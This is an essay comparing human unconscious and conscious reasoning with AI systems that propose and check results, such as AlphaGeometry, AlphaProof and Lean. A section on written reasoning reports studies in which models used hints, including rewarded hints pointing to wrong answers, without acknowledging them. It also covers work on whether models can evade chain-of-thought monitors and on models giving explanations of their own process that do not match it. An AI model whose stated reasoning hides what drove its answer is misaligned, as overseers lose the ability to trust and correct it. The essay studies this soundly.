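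Shea and Frith suggest that researchers should stop looking for tasks that are impossible without consciousness. They know of no clear case, and think that consciousness makes some kinds of processing easier, just as books can be found on a disordered shelf but are easier to find when arranged by subject. In one experiment they describe, people could combine an unseen image with an unheard sound, but only after practising consciously with similar ones. In another, people repeatedly heard a group of five sounds, four alike and then a different one. When they were asleep, their brains still reacted to the odd sound at the end of each group, but no longer reacted when a whole group departed from the established pattern. This agrees with the chaining experiment, although it is only suggestive because sleep changes much besides awareness. Brains respond to local regularities without awareness,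 but seem to need awareness, or at least benefit from it, when a regularity spans separate events.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

If chaining depends on a global workspace, evidence about the workspace is relevant to the model. The largest direct test of global workspace theory so far is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in 2025 by a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the experiment and on which results would count against them. Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain.

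The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people while they looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for different lengths of time. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, because the contents of consciousness change at both moments. The second burst was generally missing, and activity in the front of the brain carried information about some features of the images but little about others. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was on the screen, but the recordings didn't show this.

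The results fit neither theory well, but they provide little evidence for or against the subsymbolic–symbolic model. All the images were visible, so the experiment couldn't test what people do without awareness. Participants only had to watch for particular images, and didn't apply one rule to the result of another. Neither theory specifies whether the contents of consciousness are symbols. The missing second burst is a problem for one account of when broadcasting occurs, but someone could reject that account and still believe that steps of reasoning depend on conscious results.

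### Chaining and symbols

Smolensky's theory could explain the chaining result without a workspace. He tied both rule-following and consciousness to activity that persists, and a masked digit produces only weak and short-lived activity. That activity may be enough to bias a well-trained comparison, but too little to leave behind a 6 that the next step can use. Awareness and chaining would fail together because both need persistence, and consciousness itself might play no causal role.

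If an intermediate result persists without being conscious, workspace theory implies that the next step can't use it, while the persistence explanation implies that it can. Flash suppression may not be an ideal test of this, because hiding an image for a long time doesn't guarantee that the result of processing it also lasts.

These experiments support a narrower claim than that unconscious thought uses networks and conscious thought uses symbols. People can probably apply a single familiar operation to something they don't see, even an operation abstract enough to treat "7" and "seven" alike. But they apparently can't reliably use an unseen result as the starting point for another operation. This limit doesn't show that the second step needs symbols, even if, as a defender of the broader claim can argue, following rules over several steps is exactly what symbols are for. The experiments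 measured speed and accuracy, and the same limit would appear if both steps ran on networks and the first could pass on its result only when that result was strong and stable.

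## AI systems that generate with neural networks and check the results

The experiments on unseen digits couldn't show whether chaining two operations requires symbols, because researchers can't see which parts of a brain use symbols. Engineers know which parts of their systems use symbols, so these systems provide clearer evidence on the claims about order, format and control.

These systems don't provide evidence about awareness, because a theorem prover would prove the same theorems whether or not its checking component was conscious. Its success suggests that a machine can check results without awareness, but people might still need awareness to do so.

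### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems about points, lines and circles. It consists of a symbolic engine and a language model, a neural network that learns to continue text. The engine applies rules of the form "if X then Y" and solves equations about angles and lengths. For example, it can work out from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d* that *b* = *d*, because *a* + *c* equals both 2*b* and 2*d*.

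Many hard problems need an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention. The engine has no way to add one, and there are infinitely many to choose from, so this is the language model's job. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

1. The engine derives everything it can from the problem. If the theorem is among the results, the program stops.
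2. Here the engine gets stuck, so the language model proposes a construction, such as a point D halfway between B and C.
3. The engine starts again with the larger diagram. AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and both halves of the triangle share the side AD. The halves therefore match, and so do the angles at B and C.
4. If the engine is still stuck, the language model adds another construction, for up to 16 rounds.

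The program follows up to 512 alternative sequences of constructions at once. Its developers tested it on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, a general language model, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions chosen by human-written rules | 18 |
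| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The average gold medallist would solve 25.9 problems. *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024), which announced the result, compared the program to "thinking, fast and slow", in which "one system provides fast, 'intuitive' ideas, and the other, more deliberate, rational decision-making".

AlphaGeometry resembles Smolensky's imagined proof writer more than it resembles a person solving the bat-and-ball puzzle. In the puzzle, intuition supplies an answer, which rules may then correct. AlphaGeometry applies its rules first and uses the neural network only when they yield nothing more, so the network comes before the rules in each later round but not at the start. The symbolic engine also never rejects a construction as false, because a construction such as a midpoint can be useless but not false.

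The network also learned its "intuition" from examples that the rules produced. The developers generated nearly a billion random diagrams, had the engine derive facts about each, and traced each result back to the facts it depended on. This gave 100 million theorems with proofs, about nine million of which needed an added construction. Smolensky expected people to learn in a similar way, with rule-following producing the examples that train intuition.

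### Does the proposer have to be a neural network?

AlphaGeometry does much better than its symbolic engine alone, but a program without a neural network can also do well on the same 30 problems. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the network with random choice. Their program added extra points at random, ran a symbolic engine and tried again if that failed. It solved 25 of the problems. It solved 28 when they added some rules of thumb, such as adding a point where three or more lines happen to meet.

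On another 409 problems, which were harder on average, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and the rules of thumb 64%. Each method had roughly the same number of attempts.

Duan and colleagues had written a new engine that ran about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, so the comparison doesn't show how much the source of the suggestions matters. A test of that would have to attach the network, the random choices and the rules of thumb to the same engine. A later version, AlphaGeometry 2, solved all 30 problems with several language models and a better engine, so networks can clearly make good suggestions. But AlphaGeometry's success is weak evidence for the format claim, because a program can produce useful candidates for these problems with rules that fit on a page.

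### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each proof is valid. People can also export a proof and check it independently (De Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

A simple theorem is that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean, its proof is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel checks this function strictly by applying rules to symbols. It accepts the function because the result has the form "Q and P", and it would reject a function that returned the proofs in the original order, whatever P and Q stood for.

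*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that combines Lean with a neural network. The network reads the current state of a proof, meaning what is known and what remains to be shown. It suggests several next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. Lean tries each suggestion and discards those that don't work. The program spends more time on the promising branches, and Lean's kernel checks the finished proof.

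AlphaProof therefore has two kinds of inspection. The network's estimate is graded and sometimes wrong, and it determines where the program spends its effort, much as a feeling of rightness affects how long people reconsider an answer. Lean's check is exact, and a proof either passes or fails. A psychologist who observed only the finished proofs would see the result of Lean's checks and could easily miss the network's estimates.

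The developers trained AlphaProof on about 80 million formal statements, which it tried to prove or disprove, and adjusted its network according to whether Lean accepted the proofs. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with a search of 300 simulated attempts, which earlier versions couldn't match with far larger searches. Checking the network's output had improved what it produced later, as Smolensky thought inspection might.

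At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems into formal language by hand. Several problems required an answer as well as a proof, so another language model guessed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved the vast majority of the wrong ones. This is the clearest case in either system of the order and control claims, since candidates came first and checking eliminated most of them. AlphaProof solved three problems, taking two to three days on each, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that together they scored 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range.

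By late 2026, computer-checked proofs had become common in AI-generated research mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, describe AI as remarkably good at both formal and informal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, nearly half of them with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with the help of a commercial AI model.

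### A proof checker compared with a person

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but not that it is the statement the author meant to prove. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted the same blog post on 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. The post adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Someone has to read both the paper and the code and compare what they mean to notice the gap.

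Checkers can also have bugs. Xena mentions a flaw in Lean of the kind that could let it accept a false proof. Duan and colleagues found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs contained an invalid step that assumed three points lay on a line. They suspected a programming mistake.

Even with these limits, a proof checker differs greatly from a person inspecting a thought. It applies fixed rules to every step every time, whereas people check only some of their answers and often stop when an answer feels right. It also has no bias toward the candidate, but people in choice blindness experiments defended a photograph they hadn't chosen. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a solution to a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no researcher can personally verify every result they depend on. Mathematicians use Lean because human inspection doesn't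 reliably check every step.

People can also ask whether a theorem is interesting or whether a question makes sense, and no proof checker's kernel has rules for judging either. Successful proof checkers, like Smolensky's proof writer, therefore support the control claim mainly for subjects with exact rules.

### One network that proposes and inspects

Many language models now write out pages of reasoning before they answer. The same network writes an attempt, checks it and corrects it, with no separate program to apply rules. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the contest's time limits, reasoning in ordinary language without a proof checker. Their scores were high enough for a gold medal.

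A language model writes a sentence and then takes it in as input when it writes the next one. This resembles Smolensky's rule interpreter, in which one network both recalls a verbal rule and interprets it. If the model writes "9 − 3 = 6", it can use the 6 to work out 6 − 4. People couldn't chain steps like this with digits they didn't see. The main difference from Smolensky's interpreter is that the written sentence doesn't change, while a rule in human memory may fade or come back altered.

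A separate checker can catch mistakes that a network would miss when checking its own work, because whatever made a mistake plausible the first time still does. Suppose a system's first attempts are wrong 20% of the time. If a separate checker misses one mistake in ten, 2% of all attempts are undetected errors, compared with 16% if the same network does the checking and misses eight in ten. Google DeepMind similarly said it used Lean because systems that reason in ordinary language can produce plausible but incorrect steps. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

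So a separate symbolic checker isn't necessary for hard reasoning, but it makes the results more trustworthy. This weakens the format claim as an account of what inspection requires, but leaves the control claim intact, provided that the written inspection affects the answer.

### Whether the written reasoning includes what influenced the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether two models' written reasoning acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, or the answer itself in data attached to the question. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time,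 and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

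These models behaved much like the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right and never mentioned position. The experiment with models was better controlled, though, because the researchers could ask a model the same question without the hint and see whether its answer changed.

One objection is that the models could use these hints without writing anything down, since copying a professor's answer takes one step. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this point in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When they made hints hard enough that a model had to work through several steps to use them, the steps appeared in the text. Chen's results therefore show that written reasoning can leave out a simple influence, but not that the reasoning usually plays no part in producing the answer.

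A model's description of how it reached an answer can differ from the process it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some pathways in the network estimated the sum, while others computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as schoolchildren do.

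The explanation describes a correct way of adding, but apparently not the way the model used. The model had presumably learned the explanation from text that people wrote about addition, while training had separately shaped the pathways it used to add. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in much the same way. The researchers wrote that their tracing method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model also gave its explanation after it had added, and Ericsson and Simon had argued that such explanations are less reliable than thinking aloud.

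### Whether models can detect their own internal states

A model could in principle do better than guess, if some of its activity carried information about the rest. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that researchers might insert a "thought" this way, and asked whether it noticed one.

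Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when he added the pattern at the best place and strength. In 100 trials with nothing added, it never reported an inserted thought. In successful trials, it reported an inserted thought before naming the concept, so it can't have detected the thought by reading its own output.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually described the word as an accident. If he also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, sometimes with an invented reason. The result resembles choice blindness, except that the model's answer depended on whether its earlier activity matched the word, while the people in Johansson's experiment accepted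 a photograph that didn't match their earlier choice.

There are several reasons for caution:

- Four trials in five failed under the best conditions, and nobody plants concepts in a model during ordinary use.
- The ability might consist of an alarm that responds to any unusual activity, after which the added concept simply makes its own name a likely next word.
- Ely Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same 20% from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its performance collapsed when they reworded the question or offered a choice of concepts. It could still judge how strong an added pattern was, with up to 70% accuracy when guessing would give 25%.

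The last result fits the idea of an alarm quite well. A sense that something is unusual, with little information about what, would also be enough to trigger a check, as the feeling of rightness does in people.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) used a stricter standard, that a model able to introspect should predict its own behaviour better than it predicts a similar model's. They asked 21 models questions such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a closely related model's probabilities. Nisbett and Wilson had used the same logic when they compared participants' explanations with observers' guesses.

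These two studies tested different models on different kinds of self-knowledge, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that language models have a narrow and unreliable ability to detect their own states, and that most of what they write about themselves doesn't depend on it. Lindsey doesn't claim that the ability involves experience.

### Bengio's proposal for a narrow workspace

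Yoshua Bengio suggested in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017) that neural networks would reason better with a small "conscious" state selected from a much larger unconscious one. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) developed this idea using global workspace theory. In their account, fast, parallel processing (System 1) samples candidate solutions from a possibly astronomical number, most of which people never examine explicitly. The selected contents pass through a bottleneck that holds about as much information as one sentence. Harder problems therefore take several passes, which is why deliberate thought is serial.

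The selection works by attention, a standard operation in neural networks. The network scores how well each item matches a query and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, with the kind of formula that Clarion uses to choose between candidates. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Most networks use soft attention, which blends the items in proportion to their weights. Hard attention picks a single item, with the weights as probabilities.

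Goyal and Bengio consider hard attention closer to conscious thought, because people have one thought at a time and see an ambiguous drawing of a cube in only one way at any moment. They also cite evidence that networks perform better in unfamiliar situations when their parts exchange discrete messages. On this view, something like a symbol can form when network activity passes through a narrow channel, without a separate symbolic program.

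This version of the model is unusually complete because it includes all four claims. But it is a design proposal in which "conscious" means passing through the bottleneck, so a network built this way would provide no evidence about awareness. Goyal and Bengio expected designs like this to close a large gap between machine learning and human reasoning, but language models have closed much of it without a purpose-built workspace.

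Writing may give language models a rough substitute for a bottleneck. A model that chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits of information with each choice, whereas the activity behind the choice consists of thousands of numbers. But information can also bypass the text, because the model can draw on the internal activity it computed for earlier words when it writes later ones. Lindsey's experiment with the out-of-place word depended on this, since he changed the earlier activity and left the text alone.

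### The case for explicit symbolic parts

Other researchers think that a system needs real symbols inside it. Sun, who built Clarion on this principle, argues that neural networks have long had trouble with extrapolation, abstraction and explanation, and that symbolic models do these things well. Engineers can combine the two in many ways, such as embedding symbolic processing in a network, connecting separate modules, or using networks as components of a symbolic program. Sun thinks most combinations are ad hoc and that the human division between implicit and explicit processes offers a principled way to choose among them.

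Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, likewise believe that a complete model of intelligence needs both elements. Their program stores structured descriptions as patterns of numbers, much as Smolensky's tensor products do. It represents a small dog as the sum of two pairings, SIZE with SMALL and SPECIES with DOG. Undoing the pairing with SIZE gives SMALL plus some noise, which the program removes by finding the closest pattern it knows.

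Joffe and Eliasmith tested their program on puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The program solved 3.0% of the main evaluation set. OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons in text, had scored 75.7% on a similar hidden set in December 2024. Joffe and Eliasmith were aiming for a plausible model of human thinking that learns from few examples, so the score doesn't refute their theory of the mind. But it doesn't support the claim that such puzzles require explicit symbols.

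Symbolic parts have proved most useful when the user wants a guarantee that the results are correct. That is a good reason to build them into AI systems, but it has little bearing on whether people have such parts, because human reasoning is not guaranteed to be correct.

### Is written reasoning a symbolic layer?

The words in a model's written reasoning are discrete, and most of them stand for concepts, as symbols do. Symbols must also be manipulated by rules according to their form, and whether this happens to the words depends on what processes them. A model that writes "9 − 3 = 6" processes the characters as patterns of numbers, using the same arithmetic it uses for poetry, whereas a calculator program would apply rules to them. When a language model writes Lean code, its network also processes the code as patterns of numbers, but Lean's kernel processes it as symbols in the full sense.

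Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, think that people resemble these AI systems. In their view, people think in patterns of neural activity and use symbols to communicate with others and with themselves. Symbols help a person describe, justify and guide thoughts.

They support this with recordings of brain activity from people reading single words. About 100 to 150 milliseconds after a word appeared, researchers could tell its length from the recordings, but after 300 milliseconds they could not. Information about its meaning built up gradually between about 150 and 450 milliseconds. Activity for a concept was also very similar whether people saw an English word, a Portuguese word or a picture. The brain therefore seems to lose track of a word's length while it is still working out the meaning, which would be odd if it reasoned by applying rules to the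 word's form. But length is only one aspect of form, and reading a single word isn't reasoning. Someone doing algebra, for example, has to keep the form of an equation in mind.

Researchers can test whether an AI model relies on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake before the model answered. The answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, where the model had evidently reached it without relying on the text.

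Written reasoning therefore acts as a working layer when a task needs its intermediate results, but otherwise it can merely look like one. Reading it isn't enough to tell which. In a similar test with people, an experimenter could secretly alter a digit in someone's written working, as Johansson's team switched photographs, and see whether the final answer follows from the altered digit or the original.
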